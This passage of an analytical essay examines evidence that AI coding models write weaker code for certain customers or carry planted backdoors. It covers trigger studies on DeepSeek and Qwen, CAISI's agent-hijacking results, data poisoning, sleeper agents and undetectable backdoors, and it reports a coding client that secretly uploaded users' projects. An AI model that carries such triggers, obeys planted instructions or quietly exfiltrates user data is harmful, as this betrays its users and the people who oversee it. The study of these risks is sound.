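The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. With rates of 0.19 and 0.272, the required number of answers per version is 7.84 × 0.352 ÷ 0.0067, or about 410. CrowdStrike had 250 per version, so its test had a power of about 59%.

With 250 answers in each group, a gap of 8.2 points is just large enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level. But CrowdStrike could compare 120 versions with the baseline, and about six would pass that test by chance even if none had any effect. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, raised the possibility that the 27% scenario was cherry-picked. CrowdStrike did report that mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet made code significantly less secure. It may have combined all the prompts that mentioned Tibet, which would be much stronger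 evidence, but it didn't publish the rate for each version.

*gersonkroiz's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the study. The attempt covered two of the triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and found no noticeable difference. This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, because 100 answers per group would detect a gap of 8.2 percentage points only about 28% of the time. A commenter who looked at the data thought DeepSeek was writing insecure code about 85% of the time even without a trigger. CrowdStrike's figure was 19%, so the result depends heavily on how the grader defines a flaw.

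| Comparison | Flaw rates | Answers per group | Needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike: no addition and Tibetan control system | 19% and 27.2% | 250 | about 410 |
| Control system alone and Tibetan control system | 22.8% and 27.2% | 250 | about 1,500 |
| gersonkroiz: looking for CrowdStrike's difference | 19% and 27.2% | 100 | about 410 |
| Hirundo: Chinese and US defence contractor (described below) | 59% and 70% | 190 | about 290 |

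### Tests of other models

In May 2026 the American defence contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to its report *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130% when the prompt said the code was for a US government agency. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen recommended banning Chinese models from US government work, but said it had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws on purpose.

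The 130% figure is hard to assess. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* lists 3,389 test runs, but because of refusals the company scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. That would be seven or eight scored runs for each combination of model and prompt if they were spread evenly over the five models and 27 versions of the prompt. Booz Allen also tested prompts for a Chinese government agency, but its chart compares the US agency only with a prompt that names no customer. A reader therefore can't tell whether Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for Americans in particular or for any government.

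Hirundo, a company that sells modified versions of AI models, made that comparison. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company asked Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service for different customers, then attacked each working app with ready-made exploits. The result therefore doesn't rely on another model's opinion of the code. 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, reports that attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. This is the clearest published result of its kind, but it comes from one task, and 190 apps per customer is a small sample for a difference of this size.

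Luria calls the earlier findings "early evidence of backdoors", which goes further than either CrowdStrike or Booz Allen did.

Research on other kinds of prompt suggests that irrelevant details mostly don't affect the security of the code that models write. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, compared neutral prompts with prompts set in eight industries, including defence and nuclear power. Scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those from industry prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prompts named no countries or political groups, so the study did not test CrowdStrike's claim. The scanners also missed flaws in 24 of the 90 programs that the researchers checked by hand. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varied the description of the user and found no systematic effect on security flaws in code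 from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B or Google's Gemini 2.5.

Anyone who repeats these tests needs to record where the model was running and what language the questions were in. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 gave unusual answers on Chinese politics but that the copy hosted by Amazon did not. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that GLM-Z1, a Z.ai model, answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused some of the same topics in Chinese. Two honest examiners could therefore get different results from what they both call the same model.

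### The US government's evaluations

The US government evaluates Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while it works. In one test, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using the US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

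These are serious weaknesses in a model that runs commands on someone's computer. But like the defects in Huawei's code, they help any attacker, so they are not evidence of a backdoor. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. This shows political influence on the training, which is different from sabotaging the code.

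CAISI's later evaluations covered newer models:

- In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.
- In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.
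- In July 2026 it assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. NIST (2026) reported that the model appeared potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than other Chinese open-weight models.
- Later that month it tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute, as described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The test measured how well models turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while top US models, which were not named, averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

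NIST's list of publications also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026.

The July assessment covered the model inside ZCode, but testing the weights could not have found the uploads, because the client carried them out.

CAISI's results are worth checking because it belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI also chose the comparison models and used some private benchmarks that outsiders can't repeat. But these are poor reasons to dismiss the results. The weights are public, so a laboratory in any country can measure how often DeepSeek's models obey planted instructions. CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese models, such as GLM-5.2's apparent resistance to hijacking. Britain's part in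 the Kimi K3 test makes that result slightly more credible, though Britain is a close US ally.

### Planting a trigger on purpose

An attacker can create a trigger by poisoning a model's training data, which means adding chosen examples to it. For example, if enough documents contain a certain phrase followed by gibberish, the model learns to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appears in a prompt.

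Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size, although the largest models were trained on far more clean text. If each document had 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the poison would make up about one millionth of the largest dataset, which had 260 billion tokens.

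AI companies collect much of their training text from the public web, where a stranger could publish 250 pages. A planted trigger in a Chinese or American model would therefore not prove that its developer put it there. But the poisoning experiments used models much smaller than today's best, and making a model produce gibberish is easier than making it write working code with one subtle flaw. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* shows that a developer can plant the subtler behaviour, which ordinary safety training did not reliably remove.

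### What a scan can find

Backdoor scanners look for a trigger without knowing it in advance. Some search automatically for short phrases that push the model towards an unusual output. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks which fragments change the model's behaviour in the way a trigger would. The scanner needs access to the weights and works best when the trigger always produces much the same output. It would be much harder to detect a backdoor that makes the model leave out a login check slightly more often for some customers.

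Researchers can also look for meaningful patterns in a model's internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared models from different developers this way and found a pattern linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The search did not target any particular topic, so it could in principle find a bias nobody suspected. But it found a broad political tendency, and a rare trigger could leave a much fainter trace.

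Detection also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, for example loan applications into approvals and rejections.

In one design, the attacker builds a check for a digital signature into the model. To get an application approved, the attacker slightly alters it so that some of its digits form a valid signature. If secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe, an examiner who can only send inputs and read the answers can't find the backdoor, because triggering it would require forging a signature. Someone who could read the weights might notice the signature check.

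The other result applies to examiners who have the weights and the training data, and it concerns a particular training method that begins by drawing random numbers. A dishonest trainer draws them from a secretly altered distribution, and telling the altered model from an honest one is as hard as solving a mathematical problem that some modern encryption relies on. This result is stronger than the first. It is also narrower, because developers don't train coding models that way. The 2024 study of obfuscated networks extended the idea to language models under further cryptographic assumptions.

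A clean scan therefore can't guarantee that a model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor. But neither the proofs nor a clean scan is evidence that any particular model contains one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", but that is true of models from every country.

### Design or accident

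The training data would be the best evidence that the behaviour was deliberate. If an investigator found thousands of examples that paired the word "Tibet" with code that lacked password checks, and ordinary code everywhere else, it would be hard to believe the pattern was an accident. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can't check for such a pattern.

Training records could show who added the examples and why. An internal chart with a target flaw rate for each customer nationality would prove intent. If the records showed that the company had only trained the model to avoid political topics and never measured the effect on code, the insecure code was probably a side effect. A company that learned of the problem and left it alone would fall between these two cases, and the dates of its internal tests could show when it knew.

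Outsiders can gather evidence by testing related models. CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a Llama model on R1's answers. Testing the original Llama model with the same prompts would show whether the effect came from DeepSeek. Developers also often save copies of a model at different stages of training. If the effect first appears in the copy saved immediately after the political training, that training probably caused it.

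Hirundo tried something similar by altering Qwen3-Coder's weights to remove its political alignment, and Luria reports that the security gaps disappeared. This favours the explanation that the gaps were a side effect of that alignment, since a separately planted trigger might well have survived. But the alteration may have changed other things too, the samples were small, and Hirundo sells the altered models as a fix.

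Political training evidently doesn't always cause insecure code as a side effect. Booz Allen found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused sensitive requests and cited Chinese law, but the code it wrote for the US government was no worse. This result also doesn't fit a general order to Chinese companies to sabotage code for Americans, unless Moonshot ignored it.

The trigger may also be evidence that someone planted the behaviour. Suppose a model leaves out the password check in 90% of programs when the prompt contains the string "QX-7741-LUMEN", but in only 2% when one character is different. Rare strings sometimes make models behave strangely by accident, but they don't normally cause the same flaw, one useful to an attacker, so consistently, so somebody almost certainly planted that trigger.

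DeepSeek-R1's behaviour looks very different. Its triggers were ordinary names, and they raised the flaw rate by a few points instead of switching on one particular flaw. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, the code for a Tibetan financial institution contained exposed passwords but also wasn't valid PHP, so it would not have run and would have been useless to a spy. The highest rate in the figures that Tom's Hardware reported, 42.1%, was for the Islamic State, which Western governments also ban. This suggests a general reaction to names with bad associations rather than a plan aimed at Beijing's opponents, so accident is the better explanation on the published evidence. The extra flaws would be just as dangerous to a Tibetan organisation using the code whether or not they were deliberate.

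## What would show that a government was behind it

If DeepSeek's records proved that someone had deliberately trained R1 to write weak code for Tibetan customers, an investigator would still have to find out whether the idea came from the company or the Chinese government. A government can be connected to a suspect tool in four ways: the vendor may be based in its territory, it may have the power to compel the vendor, it may have directed the behaviour, or it may have used the data later. Accusers often point to the vendor's location, which is the weakest of these connections, without investigating whether the government was involved.

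### The evidence for each connection

Company registers and contracts show where a vendor is based, and so which country's laws apply to it. Even this can take some work to establish if the contract and the network traffic point to companies in different countries, as they do with ZCode.

To show that a government has the legal power to compel a vendor, a lawyer needs to establish that a law is in force and that it covers the vendor. Both facts are usually public, and neither depends on what the software does.

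It is much harder to prove that a government directed the behaviour, because the evidence has to concern that particular behaviour. Such evidence could be a written order, a payment tied to the feature, or testimony from an engineer who attended a meeting where officials asked for it.

Evidence that a government later used the data would come from the receiving end. An access log might show an agency's account downloading archives, or a prosecution file might quote a document that existed only in an uploaded project. Customers can also plant false information and watch for its use. If a shipyard puts an invented supplier's name in a private repository and a foreign navy's purchasing office then writes to that supplier, the letter would show that information from the repository had reached the navy, but not how.

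A government can have any of these connections without the others. Police can use a warrant to get records that a vendor collected for billing, so the state uses the data but had no part in collecting it. A ministry can also order a hidden upload that never works, and so receive no data.

Anthropic and Z.ai both fall under laws that let their governments demand help. But no published evidence shows that the US government asked for Claude Code's marker or that the Chinese government asked for ZCode's uploads, or that either government received the results.

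### Laws that compel vendors to help

Critics of Chinese software usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this help. People who obstruct the work risk up to 15 days' detention or prosecution. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and lawful interests, but the law doesn't require an independent judge to approve a request. Lawyers hired by Huawei argued that the law doesn't allow the government to order a company to install a backdoor. Sceptics reply that a company could hardly refuse such an order, even if the law didn't allow it.

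The nearest American equivalent is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets intelligence agencies compel American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the rules for this collection each year but doesn't approve each target. According to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), the agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year, and a provider that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day.

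In 2024 Congress widened the definition of the providers that the government can compel to assist in surveillance. Critics objected that the new wording could force ordinary Americans to help, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The Justice Department promised to apply the new definition only to the type of provider involved in a court case that began in 2022. The Senate intelligence committee called the change a "technical modification" in its statement, printed in the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024). The old definition probably already covered AI vendors that store and process customers' prompts.

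Section 702 technically expired on 12 June 2026. Congress had extended it from 30 April (U.S. Congress, 2026) but failed to agree on another extension. But existing court orders allow the collection to continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*), so American vendors still face these demands in December 2026.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 concerns ordinary criminal investigations. Congress passed it after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. The act requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction that receives a valid order to produce the data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Investigators normally need a warrant from a judge to read the contents of an account. If a German company pays an American vendor to keep its code in Frankfurt, a US court can still order the vendor to produce it.

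Either the Chinese or the American government could obtain a Berlin programmer's code from a vendor in its own country without the programmer's knowledge. Section 702's rules against targeting Americans don't protect a German. The main difference between the two systems is that an American provider can challenge a demand in court, and the US government publishes redacted court opinions and yearly counts of targets, while China publishes nothing comparable. That is a good reason to worry more about requests to Chinese vendors, but it doesn't show that a particular vendor received one.

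A law that lets a government compel companies to help it is poor evidence that a particular vendor was compelled, because the law covers every company in the country, including those that no agency has ever contacted. If the law applies to 1,000 software companies and the government has approached ten of them, a vendor has only a 1% chance of having been approached, given no other information about it. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many companies it has approached. The yearly American counts cover people and accounts, so they don't show how often agencies have asked for code from an AI developer tool.

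Secrecy rules also limit what anyone can infer from the vendor's silence. A company that is forbidden to disclose an order will look the same as one that never received an order, and a denial is weak evidence if the law would forbid an admission.

A government's power to demand data from a vendor can even count against the theory that the government was behind a tool's behavior. If US agencies wanted to know what people behind Chinese gateways were asking Claude, they could demand the prompts from Anthropic, so hiding three bits of information in the punctuation would gain them very little. This argument is weaker for ZCode, because its client collected Git histories that Z.ai's servers would not otherwise have received.

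### When a company's act counts as the state's

The International Law Commission (2001), a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out tests for connecting an act to a government in its articles on state responsibility. The articles never became a treaty, but courts and governments use them. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The articles define what an accuser has to prove, but not how much evidence is enough.

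Suppose the client for Marlin, the invented coding agent from the invented country of Norland, now secretly copies the repositories of shipyards in neighbouring Estmark.

| Article | Test | Facts that would meet it | Facts that would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | An organ of the state did it | An officer of Norland's signals agency wrote and ran the copying function as part of the job | An off-duty officer wrote it for a friend's business |
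| 5 | Norland's law gave the company governmental authority, which the company was using at the time | The company inspects foreign software for Norland's customs service and copied the code during an inspection | The same company copied the code to improve Marlin |
| 8 | The company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | A ministry sent the company a list of shipyards to copy | The ministry owns 60% of the company |
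| 11 | The state acknowledged the conduct and adopted it as its own | The prime minister declares the copying a government operation and orders it to continue | The prime minister praises the company |

According to the International Law Commission's commentary, article 4 covers junior officials and local governments as well as ministers. Under article 7, the state remains responsible even if the official broke the rules. The commentary cites the case of two Mexican officers who failed to extort money from a French citizen named Caire, took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their official status. Norland likewise couldn't escape responsibility by showing that its signals officer had ignored the agency's policy.

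Under article 5, a company acts for the state only when it is using public authority that a law specifically gives it. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, which acts for the state when it uses those powers but not when it sells tickets. A general duty to help the intelligence services, like the one in China's law, therefore probably doesn't bring every Chinese company under article 5.

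Most accusations against private vendors depend on article 8. The leading case concerned the contras, rebels whom the United States supported against Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. The International Court of Justice held the US responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the US had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test of "overall control", though the Commission notes that the tribunal was deciding a different legal question.

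According to the commentary, owning a company is not enough to make a state responsible for what the company does, but tribunals have held states responsible where they used their ownership to achieve a particular result. Norland's 60% stake in Marlin's maker would therefore be weak evidence. Minutes of a meeting at which the ministry's directors voted to copy the shipyards' code would be much stronger. If the company also copied code from hospitals without being asked to, lawyers would have to decide whether this was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it.

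The same reasoning applies to Z.ai. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the company, then known in English as Zhipu, saying that it had helped China's military modernisation. State-owned investors from Hangzhou and Zhuhai put money into it that March. These facts show ties to the Chinese state, but they would not meet article 8 for the ZCode uploads, because the state's instructions or control must relate to the uploads themselves.

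Article 11 comes from cases such as the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The students who took it were not at first acting for the state, but Ayatollah Khomeini's government endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, which made it an act of Iran. Verbal approval is normally not enough. If Norland's navy bought the shipyards' files from Marlin's maker a year after the copying, the purchase alone would probably not make the earlier copying an act of the state. If the navy then asked for next month's files, article 8 would cover the copying done in response.

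These tests also apply to the attack on axios, which Microsoft attributes to a North Korean state actor. If the group's members work for a North Korean intelligence agency and were acting in that role, article 4 makes the attack North Korea's, even without evidence that anyone ordered it. If they are criminals whom the government tolerates, investigators would need evidence that they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control.

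Proof that a government was responsible would still leave open whether it broke international law. No general treaty bans peacetime espionage, and governments disagree about when it violates another country's sovereignty. This may partly explain why governments typically don't allege violations of international law when they make official accusations over cyberattacks, a pattern noted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. At most, they allege violations of norms, which are not legally binding.

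### How Crypto AG's owners came to light

State control of a vendor is rarely as well documented as it was at Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments worldwide. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, made what a secret CIA history called a "handshake deal" with the American codebreaker William Friedman, according to the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington. Gizmodo dates the arrangement with the CIA to 1951.

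The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, later bought the company. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) describes a secret agreement they signed in Munich in 1970. According to the Crypto Museum, which advised the journalists who investigated the case, each agency owned half the shares from 12 June 1970, and the CIA owned all of them from 30 June 1994. The agencies rigged the machines so that they could easily read customers' messages.

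The United States and West Germany controlled Crypto AG, although the company was based in Switzerland and Swiss neutrality was part of the appeal of its encryption machines. They didn't need the Swiss government to compel the company to do anything. Someone judging by the company's address would have suspected Switzerland, if any country.

People had suspected Crypto AG for decades. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, wrote that the classified documents were new but the backdoors were not really news. Examining a machine could show that its encryption was weak, but incompetent design could also explain the weakness. Former employees talked, but the company could dismiss them as disgruntled.

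The case of Peter Frutiger, an engineer at Crypto, shows what the documents added. Frutiger travelled to Damascus several times to deal with complaints about the machines and, apparently without permission, fixed their weaknesses. The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century*, a reprint of the Washington Post's investigation, reports that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, then complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. In 1977 Crypto's chief executive, Heinz Wagner, who knew about the agencies' role, fired Frutiger. The CIA's historian wrote that Frutiger "had figured out the Minerva secret". Minerva was the CIA's code name for Crypto.

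In 1977, an outsider could have seen only that a company had dismissed an engineer. The internal account connects the dismissal to the repair and the NSA's complaint, which is evidence that the US government was reading the messages and that the company's chief executive was protecting its ability to do so.

The journalists had a 96-page CIA history from 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officers compiled in 2008. Gizmodo notes that the news organisations never explained how they got them, which would normally be a reason for caution. But two agencies had described the same arrangement for internal readers, with names, dates and shares that others could check. In November 2020 a Swiss parliamentary committee reported that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company. The documents are less reliable on how much the operation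 achieved. The CIA history called it "the intelligence coup of the century", and an agency may exaggerate its own success.

Most of Crypto AG's employees apparently did not know who owned it. If an engineer at Anthropic or Z.ai sincerely denies that a government was involved, the denial is good evidence only of what that engineer knows.

The documents became public 50 years after the purchase, so a lack of documents today doesn't prove a vendor innocent, though it doesn't prove guilt either. *Honing Cyber Attribution* (Canfil, 2016) argues that state backing is likely under a much narrower set of conditions than people usually assume. Secret ownership by an intelligence agency was rare even during the Cold War.

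### How investigators grade their conclusions

Investigators can be sure of one part of an accusation and unsure of another. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes between finding the machine used in an attack, the person who operated it, and the party ultimately responsible. Finding the responsible party involves legal and political judgements as well as facts. *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* similarly argues that the most advanced states no longer find it difficult to identify the machines, but that identifying the legally responsible state remains hard.

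*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2015), the best-known academic account of attribution, describes it as a way of reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. On the tactical level, investigators work out how the attack happened. On the operational level, they study its wider pattern and the kind of attacker it suggests. On the strategic level, they judge who was responsible and why, and leaders decide what to do about it.

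The tactical work on ZCode is nearly complete, since ferstar and others have shown how the client packed and uploaded projects. Operational work would establish which team at Z.ai wanted the archives and what it did with them. The strategic judgement, including whether anyone outside the company was involved, depends on unpublished records.

Rid and Buchanan summarise their argument as "attribution is what states make of it". They mean that the quality of an attribution depends on the skill, time and money a state puts into it, not that a government can make an accusation true by announcing it. States put in more when more is at stake.

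The US intelligence community published its own guide to cyber attribution in September 2018. It tells analysts to consider the attackers' habits, their infrastructure, their malware and their intent, together with information from outside sources such as security companies. It also warns that the organisation directing an attack is often the hardest thing to identify. Analysts then give one of three confidence levels:

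- High confidence means that the evidence is beyond a reasonable doubt and there is no reasonable alternative.
- Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing, and the case for any alternative is only circumstantial.
- Low confidence means that more than half of the evidence points one way, but there are significant gaps.

By these definitions, an analyst could have high confidence that Anthropic put the marker in Claude Code, because the code came in Anthropic's signed releases and an engineer on the team acknowledged it. The claim that the US government directed it would not reach even low confidence, because none of the published evidence about the marker's origin suggests government involvement.

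Governments often don't say how confident they are when they accuse each other. A study of official attributions by Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, found that only some mentioned evidence and only a few gave a level of confidence or likelihood. Without that level, readers can't tell a firm conclusion from a best guess.

### How much a government has to publish

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that accusations that a state has committed wrongful acts "should be substantiated". The group said that an attack's apparent origin in a country's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government. It also agreed that states should take reasonable steps to protect supply chains and seek to prevent the use of harmful hidden functions in technology. The UN General Assembly called on all states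 to follow the report.

These commitments are voluntary and imprecise. "Substantiated" could mean publishing the evidence or showing it privately to the accused government. The group didn't define a "harmful" hidden function, so governments could disagree about whether a marker in a prompt is one. The commitment on hidden functions is addressed to states, so a vendor hiding something in its software doesn't by itself show that its government broke the commitment.

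A government may publicly accuse another of hacking without publishing evidence. On 7 October 2016, US agencies said they were confident that Russia's government was responsible for hacking the Democratic National Committee. They provided no evidence, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* (Banks, 2017).

*The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) proposes a legal requirement that governments publish enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate an accusation. The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have resisted such a rule and treat public attribution as a political decision. Eichensehr accepts that a government may choose to stay silent, but argues that if it publicly accuses another state, it should support the claim.

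Governments object that publishing evidence can expose an informant or a hacked server and show the attackers what to change. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that states have no legal duty to disclose the information behind an attribution. These risks are real, especially when the best evidence is an intercepted conversation. But Eichensehr's test doesn't require a government to publish everything. It could release file hashes, dates and server addresses for independent researchers to compare with their own records. In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* (2019), Eichensehr notes that private attributions are often faster and more detailed than official ones, and argues for keeping many independent accusers even if states create a central attribution body.

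The cross-checking test works better for claims about what an AI tool contains than for claims about who was behind it. The NVDB published the affected versions of Claude Code, and anyone with a copy could look for the marker. A hash or version number would not let outsiders check whether a government had ordered the marker. To make that claim checkable, the accuser would need to publish something like a redacted order or the name of the official who gave it, and give outsiders a way to authenticate that evidence.

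Criminal charges can put more detail on record. In *Attribution by Indictment*, Keitner counted more than a dozen US indictments since 2014 that implicated China, Iran, Russia or North Korea in malicious cyber activity, ten of them in 2018. An indictment can name officers and describe what they did. But prosecutors need only probable cause to obtain one, far less than they need for a conviction, and the evidence never reaches a trial if the accused stay abroad.

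Since 2025, governments have continued to accuse each other of hacking without agreeing on a standard of proof. In May 2025, the Czech government blamed China for hacking its foreign ministry and said its investigation had reached a high degree of certainty. That July, UN members agreed by consensus to create a permanent forum on computer security and reaffirmed existing norms, but they set no rule on how much evidence an accuser must publish.

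In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries named three Chinese technology companies that they said supplied China's military and intelligence services, which had hacked telecoms networks around the world. The agencies published technical details that network operators could use to look for intrusions, but not the companies' contracts with the Chinese government. Outsiders could therefore check much of the agencies' account of the hacking, but not the companies' link to the state.

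In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time. A Chinese technical report listed 42 tools and linked one to DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking program. The similarity is worth investigating, but DanderSpritz leaked in 2017, so anyone who downloaded it could have copied it.

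## What each party gains from being believed

Governments that accuse each other often keep their evidence secret, and vendors that defend themselves rarely let outsiders inspect their servers. Readers then have to decide how much to trust each party's word, which depends on whether the party would have made the same claim even if it were false.

### How much an interested party's word is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a statement supports a claim. It is the probability of hearing the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false. Suppose a state newspaper would denounce a rival country's coding tool in 95% of cases where the tool had a backdoor, and in 80% of cases where it had only an embarrassing quirk. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. A reader who thought a backdoor was 50% likely before reading the denunciation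 should now think it about 54% likely.

Now suppose engineers admit to a hidden feature in 30% of cases where it exists, and in 0.5% of cases where it doesn't, perhaps because they misunderstood the question. The ratio of these rates is 60, so the same reader should be 98% sure that the feature exists. An admission against interest is much stronger evidence than a denunciation because people seldom confess to something embarrassing that they didn't do.

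One statement can contain both claims that hurt the speaker and claims that help. When Shihipar acknowledged the marker in Claude Code, its code was already public and people would have disproved a denial within hours, so admitting that it existed did Anthropic little harm. Admitting that the team had launched it deliberately was more damaging. But the purpose he gave, catching resellers and distillers, was the most favourable one available, and the admissions don't make it more credible. Z.ai also made both kinds of claim in its apology. It admitted that ZCode uploaded projects, which hurt the company, and said it had destroyed the data, which helped.

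Accusers can also speak against their own interest. Thereallo, who published the marker's code, wrote that "This is not a malicious feature", although a more alarming verdict would have attracted more attention. Belanger cites a Washington Post report on researchers at Peking University and the state-funded Chinese Academy of Sciences, who found "substantial evidence of distillation" in most Chinese models, mainly from American ones. Because those researchers had little to gain from saying so, their finding is better support for the general claim that Chinese labs copy American models than anything Anthropic could say. It doesn't confirm Anthropic's figures for any particular company.

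### The sequence around the Claude Code warning

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts |
| 2 April | Anthropic releases the first version of Claude Code with the marker |
| 10 June | Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with Alibaba in a letter to two US senators |
| 30 June | Developers publish details of the marker, and Anthropic soon promises to remove it |
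| 3 July | Alibaba tells staff that it will ban Claude Code from 10 July |
| 8 July | The NVDB warns of a backdoor, and Anthropic replies that users in China were never authorised |
| 10 July | A Chinese state newspaper calls the incident the "Trojan horse" of the AI era |
| 11–12 July | News reports forecast gains for Chinese coding tools, including ZCode |
| 18 September | ferstar publishes the findings about ZCode's uploads |

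In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) called distillation a widely used and legitimate training method. Anthropic complained that the three labs had broken its terms and regional restrictions to do it on an industrial scale.

The June letter contained a larger claim about Alibaba. According to Euronext, Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day. If an exchange means one request and one reply, a coding agent can use more than 26 on a single task. The volume could therefore come from a lab copying Claude or from a reseller's customers writing software. To tell which, Anthropic would need evidence of what users asked for or who paid for the accounts, and it holds most of those records itself.

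Alibaba's ban came about three weeks after the letter. Its memo, which Belanger quotes from the South China Morning Post, said Claude Code had been found "to carry back-door risks". CNMO's *工信部发布风险提示：Claude Code存在安全后门隐患* (2026) reports that Alibaba recommended its own coding tool, Qoder, as a replacement, and that Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, had supplied staff with Claude business accounts through an entity in Singapore. A source told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking the rules.

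Alibaba therefore had several reasons to ban the tool: the marker was real, the company faced accusations, and it had a competing product. The ban would have made sense even if Claude Code contained no backdoor, so it is poor evidence that there was one.

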